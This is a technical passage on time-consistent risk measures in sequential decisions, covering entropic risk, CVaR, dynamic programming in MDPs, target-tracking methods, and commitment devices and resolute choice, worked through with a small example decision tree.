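Hammond's theorem concerns rankings of gambles. Researchers in finance and operations research reached a related result by asking which risk measures an agent can calculate backwards, one step at a time. Suppose the first chance event leads to node i with probability p_i, and let Z_i be the payoff from there on. A risk measure ρ has the recursive property if

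ρ(Z) = ρ(V), where V equals ρ(Z_i) with probability p_i.

This is Roorda and Schumacher's tower law, with the same measure at every node.

For the average, the property holds because E[Z] = Σ p_i E[Z_i]. For the worst case, it holds because the lowest payoff overall is the lowest of the lowest payoffs in the branches. For the entropic measure, the definition gives E[exp(−λZ_i)] = exp(−λ ERM_λ(Z_i)) at each node. Averaging over the nodes,

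E[exp(−λZ)] = Σ p_i exp(−λ ERM_λ(Z_i)),

and applying −(1/λ) log to both sides yields

ERM_λ(Z) = −(1/λ) log Σ p_i exp(−λ ERM_λ(Z_i)).

The right-hand side is the entropic measure of a gamble that pays ERM_λ(Z_i) with probability p_i, which is what the recursion requires.

The table applies each measure to the policy of gambling at A and going left at B, with α = 0.1 and λ = 1.

| Measure | Left, valued at B | Whole policy, step by step | Whole policy, all at once |
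|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.7 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Worst case | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Entropic | −0.068 | 1.475 | 1.475 |
| CVaR | −2 | −2 | 0.7 |
| VaR | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Half average, half CVaR | −0.65 | 0.543 | 1.285 |

CVaR falls from 0.7 to −2 because composing it applies its pessimism twice. CVaR at level α is the lowest average obtainable by reweighting the outcomes when no probability may grow by more than a factor of 1/α, which is ten at level 0.1. Seen from A, the probability of −2 can therefore rise from 0.01 to at most 0.1. A step-by-step calculation allows a factor of ten at the first chance event and another ten at B, which is enough to raise that probability to 1. In terms of multiple priors, CVaR is the lowest average over a set of distributions, but that set does not contain every combination of the distributions allowed at the separate nodes.

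With the entropic measure, the agent prefers going right at B whether it evaluates the choice from A or from B. At λ = 1, going right is worth 0 at B and going left is worth −0.068. From A, gambling and then going right is worth 1.506, while gambling and then going left is worth 1.475. The difference is smaller from A because the agent reaches B only one time in ten. Preferences at the two nodes agree for any λ and any tree with payoffs at the end points, because raising the value at one node, with the rest unchanged, always raises the value at the start.

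### Only the entropic family remains

*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* summarises a 2009 proof by Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer that every law-invariant, time-consistent and "relevant" risk measure belongs to the entropic family, which includes the average as a limit. Relevance is a technical condition that excludes measures unaffected by the worst possible outcome.

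Hammond's theorem permits any utility function, whereas this result permits only exponential and linear ones because it requires translation invariance, which means that adding a sure payment to a gamble raises its value by exactly the amount paid. An agent with logarithmic utility also plans consistently, but it becomes less cautious as it gets richer, so a sure payment raises the value of a risky gamble by more than the amount paid. Only exponential and linear utility keep the agent's attitude to a given gamble the same at every level of wealth.

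When rewards arrive over time, an agent with exponential utility can plan without tracking what it has already earned, unlike an agent with logarithmic utility. Since exp(−λ(x + y)) = exp(−λx) exp(−λy), a past reward x multiplies the utility of every remaining plan by the same factor, which does not change how the plans rank.

Many writers on risk also want a measure to be coherent, which requires, among other things, that doubling all payoffs doubles the value. The entropic measure violates this requirement. At λ = 1, going left at B is worth −0.068, but doubling the payoffs to 2 and −4 makes it worth −1.72. The agent is far more cautious about the larger gamble, and a change of currency would change its choices unless it adjusted λ. Shapiro and Li report that among law-invariant coherent measures, only the average and the worst case allow the recursion. These are the limits of the entropic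 measure as λ goes to zero and infinity. A planner who wants law invariance, coherence and the recursion must therefore either ignore risk or consider only the worst case.

### Discounting

The agreement between A and B breaks down if the agent discounts later payoffs. For a discount factor γ, the definition of the entropic measure gives

ERM_λ(γX) = γ ERM_γλ(X).

Discounting shrinks a gamble, and the entropic agent is less cautious about smaller gambles. An agent with risk aversion λ today therefore evaluates a gamble one step away as if its risk aversion were γλ.

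In the tree, the agent prefers left at B if its risk aversion is below about 0.93 and right if it is higher. Suppose λ = 1 and the payoffs at B arrive one step after the 2 in the winning branch, with a discount factor of 0.9. From A, the agent evaluates the choice at B with a risk aversion of 0.9. It plans to go left, because the gamble is then worth 1.519, compared with 1.506 if it goes right. Once it reaches B, the payoffs there are immediate, and if it re-plans with λ = 1, it goes right.

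The agent reverses its plan because it restarts the discounting at B. If it continued to discount payoffs back to A, it would use a risk aversion of 0.9 at B and keep to its plan. More generally, an agent that starts with a risk aversion of λ needs one of λγᵗ after t steps. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* credits Hau and colleagues with showing that adding the time step to the state is enough to plan this way. The drawback is that the agent's risk aversion depends on the time step. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, it falls to only 0.12 after twenty steps.

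### Dynamic programming over plain states

The same paper proves a stricter impossibility result for a different kind of risk. Its agent doesn't know the transition probabilities of its MDP but has a probability distribution over them. For each possible set of transition probabilities, the agent calculates a policy's average discounted return, and it then applies a risk measure to the distribution of these averages. The risk measure therefore covers uncertainty about the model, and randomness within each model affects only the averages.

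The paper examines when dynamic programming works in this setting with values that depend only on the current state. For every discount factor below 1, the value of each state must equal the risk measure applied to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Among law-invariant measures that never fall when payoffs rise, only the average, the worst case and the best case meet this condition.

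Discounting rules out the entropic risk measure (ERM). Suppose the first step is certain, gives no reward and leads to a state with an uncertain value X. This is worth ρ(γX) when evaluated all at once and γρ(X) when evaluated step by step. Dynamic programming requires the two to be equal for every γ, but under the entropic measure the first is γ ERM_γλ(X) and the second is γ ERM_λ(X). Kupper and Schachermayer required the recursion to hold only without discounting, so the two results don't conflict. In 2023, Marthe and colleagues reached the same conclusion as Kupper and Schachermayer for ordinary chance over a finite number of steps.

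CVaR passes this test because halving all payoffs halves it. But it fails when a step can lead to either of two states with independent uncertain values X and Y. Dynamic programming then requires ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y), but diversification can make the CVaR of the sum higher than the sum of the CVaRs. The two loans in the first section each have a CVaR of −80 at level 0.05, but together they have a CVaR of about −103 rather than −160.

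Almost no measure except the average meets both requirements. Together they imply that a measure gives the mean of many independent copies of X the same value as X. By the law of large numbers, that mean is almost certain to be close to E[X], so any measure that responds smoothly to small changes in the distribution must equal the average. The worst and best cases are exceptions because they give full weight to an extreme outcome however unlikely it becomes.

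Even the average can be planned consistently only if the transition probabilities are redrawn at every step. With fixed probabilities, only the worst and best cases qualify. The paper's counterexample for the average can be described as a machine that earns a reward of 1 in every period it runs. The machine survives each period with the same unknown probability, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of one half, its average value is 2 log 2, or about 1.386. A dynamic programming step that starts from this value uses the average survival probability of one half and returns 1 + ¼ × 1.386, or about 1.347. This is too low because a machine that has survived for a while probably has a high survival probability, and the state "running" does not record this.

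Despite this result, an agent can optimise CVaR by adding information to the state, or by giving up law invariance and using a nested objective.

### Criteria that fit the plan

These impossibility results all depend on the agent using the same measure at every stage. Many more objectives can be planned consistently if the measure may change between stages. Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler showed how to decompose a law-invariant coherent measure into measures for the later stages, and Moghimi and Ku use their result to interpret policies. For CVaR, the level at a later node is α times the factor by which the initial CVaR inflates the probability of reaching that node. In the tree, CVaR at A inflates the probability of B tenfold, so the level at B is 1, as Gagne and Dayan found the agent would need.

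Moghimi and Ku calculate these levels only after finding the best policy, to explain what it does. They caution against using the breakdown to search for a policy, because Hau and colleagues showed that such a search can miss the best one.

Shapiro and Li start from a policy instead of an objective. They assume that no other policy is uniformly better, meaning that for any alternative action in any state, there is some event with positive probability in which the given policy does at least as well. They then construct a criterion for each state under which the policy is time-consistent. Restated in payoffs, the criterion subtracts the given policy's payoff from the alternative's in each event, keeps only the events in which the given policy does at least as well, and applies the risk measure to the result. The given policy scores 0, and no alternative can score more.

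The construction works for either action at B. It supports going left with a criterion that evaluates the outcome in the case where left succeeds and right earns 1 less, and going right with one that evaluates the outcome in the case where left fails and earns 2 less than right. Shapiro and Li acknowledge that their criteria depend on the policy and are not law-invariant.

Their condition is also weaker than "uniformly better" suggests, because it compares only the immediate payoffs at each stage. Suppose two actions each have an immediate payoff of 0, but the first leads to a certain later payoff of 10 and the second to 0. A policy that takes the second action satisfies the condition, since the immediate payoffs are equal. The constructed criteria measure the later payoff relative to what the policy itself would earn in that state, so they score both actions at 0. The policy therefore ties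 for best at every stage and counts as time-consistent, even though it gives up a certain 10.

If a plan this bad can pass a consistency test, what the test rules out must depend on how it restricts later criteria. The results of Hammond and of Kupper and Schachermayer require the agent to judge what remains at B as it would judge the same gamble at the start. CVaR fails under that restriction, but an agent that cares about the worst tenth of all cases, counted from A, has no obvious reason to accept the restriction.

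## Keeping the original plan by tracking past outcomes

An agent at B that still cares about the worst tenth of all cases, counted from A, can re-plan and arrive at its original plan again if it brings from A either a target for its total payoff or the CVaR level it should now apply. A target lets the agent find the best policy as well as follow it. A CVaR level is reliable for evaluating a policy the agent already has, but several published algorithms went wrong by using levels to search for a policy.

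### A target for the total payoff

Kang Boda and Jerzy Filar proposed the simplest objective of this kind in 2006, after showing that CVaR can be time-inconsistent. Their agent picks a target and minimises the probability that its total payoff falls below it. With a target of 1 in the small tree, the agent misses with probability 0.01 if it gambles and then goes left, with probability 0.1 if it gambles and then goes right, and with probability 1 if it takes the sure 0.3. It therefore gambles and plans to go left. At B, going left misses the target with probability 0.1 and going right misses it with probability 1, so the agent carries out its plan.

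This is expected utility with a utility of 1 for reaching the target and 0 for missing it, so Hammond's theorem permits it. It is crude, because missing the target by 0.01 counts as much as missing it by 1,000. An agent that wants the best value-at-risk can look for the highest target that some policy misses with probability below α. In the tree, that target is 1 at α = 0.1. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) minimises a probability of this type by dynamic programming, on a state that includes a running target.

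Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott extended the idea to CVaR in 2011. Their agent minimises the expected size of the shortfall instead of its probability. The method rests on the formula for CVaR in the first section, which is itself a maximum over targets b. Since the agent is also maximising over policies, it can take the two maxima in either order:

max over policies of CVaR_α(Z) = max over b of { b − (1/α) × min over policies of E[(b − Z)⁺] }.

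Once b is fixed, the problem inside the braces is again an expected-utility problem, with the utility function −(b − z)⁺. The best policy for a given b is therefore time-consistent, apart from ties.

At b = 1, an agent at B expects a shortfall of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 if it goes left and 1 if it goes right, so it goes left. At A, the expected shortfall of gambling and then going left is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the formula gives 1 − 0.03/0.1 = 0.7, which is the CVaR of that policy.

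The agent still has to find the right target. The table shows b − E[(b − Z)⁺]/0.1 for each policy at several values of b.

| Target b | Gamble, then right | Gamble, then left | Sure payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | −6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.7 | −15 |

The highest value is 0.7, and any target b from 1 to 2 achieves it. As b increases, the best score rises to 0.3 at b = 0.3, where the sure payoff is best, then drops before climbing to 0.7. A search that makes small adjustments to b could therefore stop at b = 0.3 and select the sure payoff.

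### Why the naive agent changes its mind

When the naive agent applies CVaR afresh at B, it also chooses a new target. Going right is worth 0 there, with a best target of 0, and going left is worth at most −2, whatever the target. So the agent lowers its target from 1 to 0. With this new target, going right has no shortfall and going left has an expected shortfall of 0.2, so it goes right.

The naive agent therefore reverses its plan because it resets its objective, not because it re-plans. An agent that keeps b = 1 can discard its policy at B, compute a new one, and still go left.

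Keeping the target violates consequentialism, because the right value of b depends on a branch the agent can no longer reach. If the winning branch paid 0 instead of 2, the better of the two gambling policies would be to go right at B, with a target of 0. But the missed branch affects the choice at B only through b, so the agent does not need to remember everything that could have happened. This partly answers Wakker's practical worry about giving up consequentialism, though it does not explain why an agent at B should accept a target set at A.

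### What the agent has to remember

In the tree, the agent receives nothing until it reaches an end point. In problems where rewards arrive along the way, it must also keep a running total of them. Suppose the agent has a target of 1 and reaches B with 0.9 already earned, so it needs 0.1 more. Going right leaves a shortfall of 0.1, while going left has an expected shortfall of 0.1 × 2.1 = 0.21, so the agent goes right. If it had earned nothing, it would go left. The best action at B depends on the past only through the remaining target.

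Write W(s, c) for the smallest expected shortfall the agent can achieve from state s with a remaining target of c. At the end, W(s, c) is c if c is positive and zero otherwise. Before that,

W(s, c) = min over actions of E[W(s′, c − r)],

where r is the reward and s′ the next state. The agent solves this backwards and starts with c = b. If it discounts rewards, it must also track the discount factor it has reached, as Moghimi and Ku do. Haskell, Gupta and Shao (2024), in *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes*, call such a summary of the past an information state, and count both the running total and the level of CVaR as examples.

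When the remaining target is higher than anything the agent can still earn, minimising the expected shortfall is the same as maximising average earnings. When the target is so low that the agent cannot miss it, every action has an expected shortfall of zero. The agent then needs a second criterion, such as average earnings, to avoid throwing away money that makes no difference to the tail.

Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, turn this into an ordinary MDP by counting, at each step, the change that the step makes to the final penalty. These changes add up to the final penalty on every path. With b = 1 and nothing earned so far, the shortfall on arrival at B is 1. Going right leaves it at 1, while going left cuts it to 0 with probability 0.9 and raises it to 3 with probability 0.1, an average change of −0.7. Any program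 that can minimise an average penalty can then solve the problem for a fixed b. Chávez and Li also show that the best policy can be deterministic and depend on the past only through the running total.

The running total can take any value in an unbounded range, so a program has to approximate it, and many researchers have considered the method too slow for that reason. The cost in data is more encouraging. Chávez and Li consider an agent that does not know the transition probabilities and has to estimate them from samples. With S states, A actions and T stages, each costing between 0 and 1, the number of samples that suffices to get within ε of the best value is of the order of

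S × A × T⁴ × L² / ε²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. L measures how steeply the penalty can change. Evaluating a given policy takes T³ instead of T⁴. Only the original states count towards S, although the agent plans on a larger state space, because it can calculate the running total and does not have to learn how it changes.

For an agent that maximises the average, L is 1, and Chávez and Li note that their bounds match the optimal ones. For CVaR, L is 1/α, so moving from level 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the general bound by a hundred. An analysis that uses more of CVaR's structure may lower this upper limit, but some increase is unavoidable because an agent that optimises for the worst hundredth of cases rarely sees them.

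### Several targets at once

A mixture of CVaRs needs a target for each level in the mixture. For the half-and-half mixture of average and CVaR_0.1, the average needs none, so the agent maximises

½ E[Z] + ½ { b − E[(b − Z)⁺]/0.1 }

with b = 1. At B, going left scores −0.65 and going right scores −4.5, so the agent keeps to its plan. The naive agent scores right at 0 instead, because it has lowered its target.

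A spectral measure whose weights decline smoothly mixes infinitely many levels, and a concave function replaces the single target. Bäuerle and Alexander Glauner approximated this function with straight segments and used general-purpose optimisation to search for the best one. Moghimi and Ku avoid this search by alternating between two steps. Their program first estimates the distribution of returns under its current policy and calculates the function that fits that distribution, then finds the best policy for that function.

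Moghimi and Ku prove that, with the function held fixed, the error after k updates is at most φ(0) γᵏ⁺¹ G, where γ is the discount factor, G is the largest possible return, and φ(0) is the weight on the worst outcome. For CVaR at level 0.1, φ(0) is 10, so a strict objective starts with a larger possible error but converges at the same rate. They also prove that the value never falls from one round to the next, but this does not guarantee that it reaches the maximum.

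The alternation can stall even in the small tree. If the program starts with the sure payoff, its target is 0.3. At that target the sure payoff has no shortfall, while both gambling policies have some, so the program keeps the sure payoff and the target stays at 0.3. With a single CVaR, one can guard against this by trying many values of b, but this is much harder when the unknown is a function.

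In experiments, Moghimi and Ku's program learned policies that fitted the chosen spectral measure, and they report that it outperformed earlier risk-neutral and risk-sensitive programs in various settings. In the trading task described earlier, however, it did slightly worse than the fixed-level program at level 0.2. No program can beat an exact optimiser of static CVaR on that measure, so theirs must have missed the best policy at that level, either because it stopped improving too soon or because its estimates were inaccurate.

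### Tracking the level of caution

Instead of a target, the agent can carry the level at which it should apply CVaR. Pflug and Pichler's decomposition theorem gives the rule. Suppose the first chance event leads to node i with probability p_i, and let Z_i be the payoff from there on under a fixed policy. In payoffs, the theorem is

CVaR_α(Z) = min over w of Σ w_i CVaR_{αw_i/p_i}(Z_i),

where the weights w_i are zero or more, add up to 1, and satisfy w_i ≤ p_i/α. Each w_i is the inflated probability of reaching node i, and the subscript is the new level there.

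In the tree, B has probability 0.1, so its weight w can be as high as 1. If the agent plans to gamble and go left, the sum is 1.7 − w for any w of at least 0.1. The sum is lowest at w = 1, where it equals 0.7. The level at B is then 0.1 × 1/0.1 = 1, and at that level the agent keeps to its plan.

The level always lies between 0 and 1, so a program can cover the whole range with a fixed grid, which it cannot do for a running total. Yinlam Chow and colleagues used this in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) to build an algorithm that works backwards and picks the best action for every combination of state and level. The algorithm also seemed to give the best policy for every starting level in a single computation. Several other groups adopted or extended it.

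In the small tree, the algorithm gives the correct value of 0.7. But *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a problem in which it fails however fine the grid is. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, and α is 0.5. In the second state, it receives a reward of 10. In the first, it chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a risky action that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

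If the agent takes the sure 0, the first state fills the worst half of cases and the CVaR is 0. If it takes the risky action, the worst half consists of the −50, with probability 0.2, and part of the 10s, so the CVaR is

(0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14.

The best achievable value is therefore 0, yet the algorithm calculates 4.

The algorithm gets the order of the choices wrong. The minimum in the theorem acts like an opponent who sees the agent's policy and then picks the weights that give it the lowest value. If the policy takes the sure 0, the opponent puts all the weight on the first state, and the value is 0. If it takes the risky action, the opponent gives that state a weight of 0.4, and the value is −14. The algorithm picks an action separately for each level, which in effect lets the agent see the weights before it acts. The agent can then choose the risky action when the weight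 is 1, for a value of 40, and the sure 0 when the weight is 0.4, for a value of 6. The opponent then does best with a weight of 0.6, which gives 4, but no policy achieves this value. The two actions also tie at that weight, and an agent that breaks the tie in favour of the risky action ends up with −14.

The theorem itself is correct, because it evaluates a policy that does not change with the weights. Hau and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the error because the calculation gives the right answer whenever it is tested on a fixed policy. They show that value-at-risk does not have this problem, because its decomposition takes a maximum over levels instead of a minimum, and exchanging that with the maximum over policies does not change the result. Methods that track the running total are also unaffected.

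Mathieu Godbout and Audrey Durand trace the failure further in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. They define a policy's evaluation gap as the value the algorithm assigns to it minus its true CVaR, and prove that the gap is never negative. In the two-state problem, the algorithm can settle on a policy that takes the sure 0 at levels up to 0.6 and the risky action at higher levels. Starting from 0.5, the algorithm calculates a level of 0.6 in the first state, so the agent takes the sure 0 there. The true CVaR of always doing this is 0, and calculating it correctly requires a level of 1 in that state. But at level 1 the policy takes the risky action, so no level fits both the agent's behaviour and the correct evaluation, and the gap is 4. Policies that ignore the level have no gap.

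Godbout and Durand also prove that no repair can deliver the best policy for all starting levels at once. In their example, the agent has three actions in one state. The best policies for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all arrive in that state at level 0.5, but each requires a different action, so a table that lists one action for each state and level must be wrong for at least two of the starting levels. It is an open question whether the method can be adapted to find the best policy for a single starting level.

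An exact solution based on the running total works for every starting level, although Godbout and Durand describe methods that use the running total as limited to one level too. The smallest expected shortfall W(s, c) does not depend on α, so one complete table of it works for every level, and only b has to be chosen again. In the tree, α = 0.02 leads to b = 0.3 and the sure payoff, while α = 0.5 leads to b = 2 and the gamble. The complete table is difficult to compute when c can take any value.

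### Caution after good luck

An agent that keeps its original objective may not show a steady attitude to risk. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, simulated an agent travelling across a grid from the bottom left corner to a goal on the right, with a pit of lava along the bottom row and moves that do not always go as intended. The precommitted agent starts on a fairly risky route and, if it survives, keeps further from the pit towards the end. The agent that re-plans at a fixed CVaR level does not become more cautious late in the journey. An agent with a nested objective, which applies CVaR again at every step, climbs straight to the top before crossing.

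Gamblers often take bigger risks with money they have just won, which psychologists call the house money effect. Gagne and Dayan describe the precommitted agent's behaviour as the inverse. They explain it with a simpler problem, in which an agent must survive a series of steps to collect a reward of 1 and has a 5 per cent chance of dying at each step. If the agent starts with α = 0.3, it considers the worst 0.3 of outcomes. These include the 0.05 in which it dies at the first step, so the other 0.25 must come from the 0.95 in which it survives. Its level after surviving is therefore 0.25/0.95, or about 0.26, and after surviving another step it is about 0.22. Each time the agent survives, it considers a smaller and worse share of the outcomes that remain possible.

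Good luck does not always have this effect. The investor in Rudloff and colleagues' example plans to take risks only after a good first period, because even a loss would then leave the final wealth at the target of 0.75. In the grid, falling into the pit would still take a lucky agent below its target. How past luck affects caution depends on whether the remaining risks can still take the agent below b.

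After bad luck, the agent may become completely indifferent to risk, as it does at B in the tree. Someone who adopted CVaR to avoid disasters may not want this.

### The same idea for sets of models

The update rule of infra-Bayesianism offers a similar remedy for worst-case planning over a set of probability distributions, as in the multiple-priors model. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced the theory in a series of posts in 2020. When an event occurs, the infra-Bayesian agent conditions each distribution on it, but also keeps the event's prior probability under that distribution and the expected payoff from the branches not taken. The obvious update, which only conditions each distribution, would discard both.

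CVaR at level 0.1 fits this scheme because it is the lowest average over all distributions that inflate no probability more than tenfold. One of these distributions assigns a probability of 0.9 to the winning branch and 0.1 to left failing. Conditioning it on B makes failure certain, so an agent that discards the winning branch values left at −2 and goes right. The infra-Bayesian agent adds the winning branch's contribution, 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, to the −0.2 from failure, and values left at 1.6 under this distribution. The worst distribution for going left is now the one that gives winning no probability. Under that distribution, left is worth 0.7 and right is worth 0, so the agent goes left, as planned. This works for any set of distributions, including sets for which the agent cannot work backwards with the multiple-priors model. However, the agent has to know what its policy would have earned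 in the branches it missed.

### When the model turns out to be wrong

The agent chose b = 1 for a particular set of probabilities. If it later learns that they were wrong, the threshold method does not determine whether or how to change b. Keeping b = 1 sometimes works well. In the earlier case where the agent discovers at B that going left fails with probability 0.4, the expected shortfall at b = 1 is 1.2 for going left and 1 for going right, so the agent correctly switches to going right.

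In other cases, keeping the old target leads to the wrong choice. Suppose the agent learns at B that the gamble leads there half the time, instead of one time in ten. Nothing about left or right has changed, so with b = 1 it still goes left. If it had known this at A, it would have valued gambling and then going left at −0.5, and gambling and then going right at 0. By its original criterion, it should now lower its target to 0 and go right, because of a fact about a chance event that is already over.

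To stay faithful to its criterion, an agent therefore has to solve the whole problem again as seen from A, with the new probabilities, and take its target from that solution. The naive agent instead chooses a target for only the part of the problem that remains. Solving the whole problem again also requires the agent to remember the entire tree, including the branches it did not reach, so a single number is no longer enough.

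If the agent knew at A that its probabilities might be wrong, and how likely each alternative was, it can avoid this by treating the discovery as one more chance event. Its policy then specifies what to do after each possible discovery, its state includes its current beliefs, and the target chosen at A remains valid. If the agent discovers something it did not foresee, it has to decide whether it committed at A to the number b or to the criterion that produced it.

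## Commitment devices and resolute choice

An agent at B can use the target b = 1 to work out what its original plan requires, but nothing forces it to use that target instead of a new one. If it reevaluates its options at B using CVaR at level 0.1, going left is worse than going right by 2. Strotz thought such an agent would keep its plan only with an outside device. Wakker notes that Machina and McClennen argue it can keep its plan without one.

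### The price of a commitment device

A commitment device is an arrangement an agent makes in advance to remove or penalize later options. An investor who expects to lose their nerve could choose a fund that allows no early withdrawals, sign a contract with a penalty for selling, hand the account to a manager, or program their trades beforehand.

The sophisticated agent in the small tree knows that it would go right at B, so without a device it values the gamble at 0 and takes the sure 0.3. A device that removes the option of going right makes the gamble worth 0.7. A fee paid in every case lowers CVaR by the amount of the fee, so the agent would pay up to 0.4 at A for the device. The naive agent expects to go left at B, so it values the gamble at 0.7 with or without the device and pays nothing. It then gambles and goes right, a policy worth 0. The device would have raised this to 0.7, a larger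 gain than the sophisticated agent's 0.4.

The agent will accept a much higher fee if it pays only when it wins. A fee of 1, taken from the winning payoff of 2, leaves CVaR at 0.7 because the cases at B still make up the worst tenth. The agent would agree to a fee of up to about 1.44, beyond which the sure 0.3 would be better. At that fee, the seller would collect 1.3 on average, more than three times what it could charge in advance.

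A penalty deters the agent at B from going right only if it is larger than 2. With a penalty of 1, the agent still goes right and ends up with −1, which is worse than having no penalty. An effective penalty doesn't reduce the agent's payoff, because the agent never incurs it. For the same reason that the penalty must exceed 2, an agent at B would pay up to 2 to get out of a device. A device run by another party is therefore reliable only if that party will not sell a release for less than 2.

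Delegation works only if the delegate would choose what the agent at A wants. In this tree, a delegate who maximises the average would go left at B, as planned. If the gamble led to B half the time, the same delegate would still go left, but the agent at A would want to go right.

The value of a commitment device can be small. In Rudloff and colleagues' example, a sophisticated investor would hold the safe asset throughout and would give up about 3 per cent of their wealth for a device that secured the original plan. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2019), in *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk*, study preferences that treat attitudes to time and to risk separately. They derive conditions under which resolute, naive and sophisticated investors all make the same choices, so a device would be worth nothing. In the published version, they add that reasonable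 departures from these conditions can cause surprisingly small departures from time consistency.

*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 1998) sets the standard that a rational agent should never pay to avoid receiving information before it decides. Paying for a device also breaks this standard. The sophisticated agent would pay up to 0.4 to choose between left and right before the first chance event, which has the same effect as a device. It could get the same result free by going left at B.

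### Fixing an action or fixing a rule

A device that fixes an action can do harm if the agent learns something before it acts. Suppose that a warning arrives at B with probability q, and that after a warning left fails with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1. Going left then averages −0.2. The cases at B still make up exactly the worst tenth, so the CVaR at A is the average outcome at B:

always left: 0.7(1 − q) − 0.2q = 0.7 − 0.9q

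left unless warned: 0.7(1 − q).

With q = 0.5, a device that commits the agent to left gives 0.25, so the agent should take the sure 0.3 even if the device is free. A device that commits the agent to the rule gives 0.35, so it is worth up to 0.05, the gain over the sure 0.3.

An agent can commit in advance and still respond to what happens later. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* makes this point about "updateless" agents, which choose a policy from the standpoint they had before observing anything. Such a policy can prescribe different responses to different observations.

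Some commitment devices, such as a flat penalty for going right, cannot enforce a rule of this kind. At level 0.1, an agent at B values left at −2 with or without a warning, because the worst tenth of outcomes are all failures either way. A penalty above 2 therefore makes it go left in both cases, and a smaller penalty does so in neither. The contract would have to waive the penalty after a warning, but an agent that wants to go right has a reason to claim that a warning has arrived, so the waiver must depend on evidence that the agent cannot produce at will. The waiver also covers only the warnings that someone thought of at A.

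### Risk that the agent has already borne

Machina (1989) gives up consequentialism in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, so his agent need not want to go right at B. He describes a risk the agent has borne as "gone in the sense of having been consumed", not in the sense of being irrelevant (quoted in Lotito, *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*).

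Lotito shows how to put this into a formula. The agent keeps its original criterion and applies it at B to the whole gamble, including the branch that has closed. In the small tree, the value at B of a continuation Z is

V_B(Z) = CVaR_0.1 of a gamble that pays 2 with probability 0.9 and Z with probability 0.1.

This gives 0.7 for left and 0 for right, the same values as at A. The agent prefers left and needs no willpower to choose it. For CVaR, using the target from the previous section gives the same choice with a shorter calculation.

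The formula needs an entry for what would have happened in the closed branch, but this is unclear if the agent would also have had a choice there. In Wakker's example, a fair coin decides which choice the agent faces. After heads, it can take a 50% chance of $112, a 50% chance of $100, or a sure $40. After tails, it can take a 50% chance of $100 or a sure $40. The agent's rank-dependent criterion favours planning to take the $112 gamble after heads and the $100 gamble after tails.

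Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent ranks its other two options. The usual method assumes that the agent would have gambled after tails, as planned. The $100 gamble then scores 24.2 and the sure $40 scores 23.9. Wakker instead pairs each option with the choice after tails that gives it the highest score. The sure $40 then beats the gamble, with a score of 25.7, because taking $40 in both cases removes all risk. He argues that the usual method makes the ranking of these two options depend on a third, the $112 gamble, which fixed the plan for tails. Under either method, an agent with Machina's preferences has to consider decisions it never faced.

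### Acting against a fresh evaluation

McClennen's agent also goes left at B because it resolved to at A, but it would go right if it judged the options afresh. Lotito considers this model substantially equivalent to Machina's, since both agents carry out the original plan. They differ in whether the agent has a temptation to resist, which could matter at higher stakes. If every payoff were a thousand times larger, Machina's agent would still go left without temptation, but McClennen's would have to pass up an option that looked better by 2,000 instead of 2.

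Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, says one can define an agent's preference at B as what it would choose if it had no other decision to make. Its choice in the full tree can then differ from its preference. He is replying to the possible objection from economists that going left reveals a preference for left.

McClennen defends resolve by its results. In an example that Lotito retells, an agent prefers a sure $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 0.33 chance of $2,500 to a 0.34 chance of $2,400. The agent must first choose between two branches. The upper branch leads with probability 0.34 to a choice between the sure $2,400 and the 33/34 chance of $2,500, and otherwise pays nothing. The lower branch pays $2,401 with probability 0.34 and $1 otherwise.

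The naive agent enters the upper branch planning to gamble on the $2,500, but takes the $2,400 if it gets to choose. This leaves it with a prospect exactly one dollar worse than the lower branch. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would make the same switch, so it takes the lower branch. The resolute agent enters the upper branch and sticks with the gamble, the plan all three agents rank highest at the start.

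*Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (McClennen, 1993) makes a similar argument about people who could benefit from shared rules. The standard theory of rational choice treats a rule as no more than a "maxim", and people who see rules this way have to settle for second best. In the small tree, second best is the sure 0.3.

### What the later self gains

The agent at A clearly benefits from resolve, but the agent at B has to go left. McClennen describes resolute choice as cooperation between an agent's present self and its later selves. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, he argues that the later self has an incentive to honour the resolution when resolute choice is best for the selves together.

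Jaffray's 1998 paper contains an example that fits this description. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent first goes down or up. If it goes up, a fair coin decides whether it can bet on red or black (heads) or on red or yellow (tails). With a small bonus set at 1, the payoffs are:

| Plan | Heads: red | Heads: black | Heads: yellow | Tails: red | Tails: black | Tails: yellow |
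|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 1 | 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| Up, then black or yellow | 2 | 102 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 102 |
| Up, then red | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

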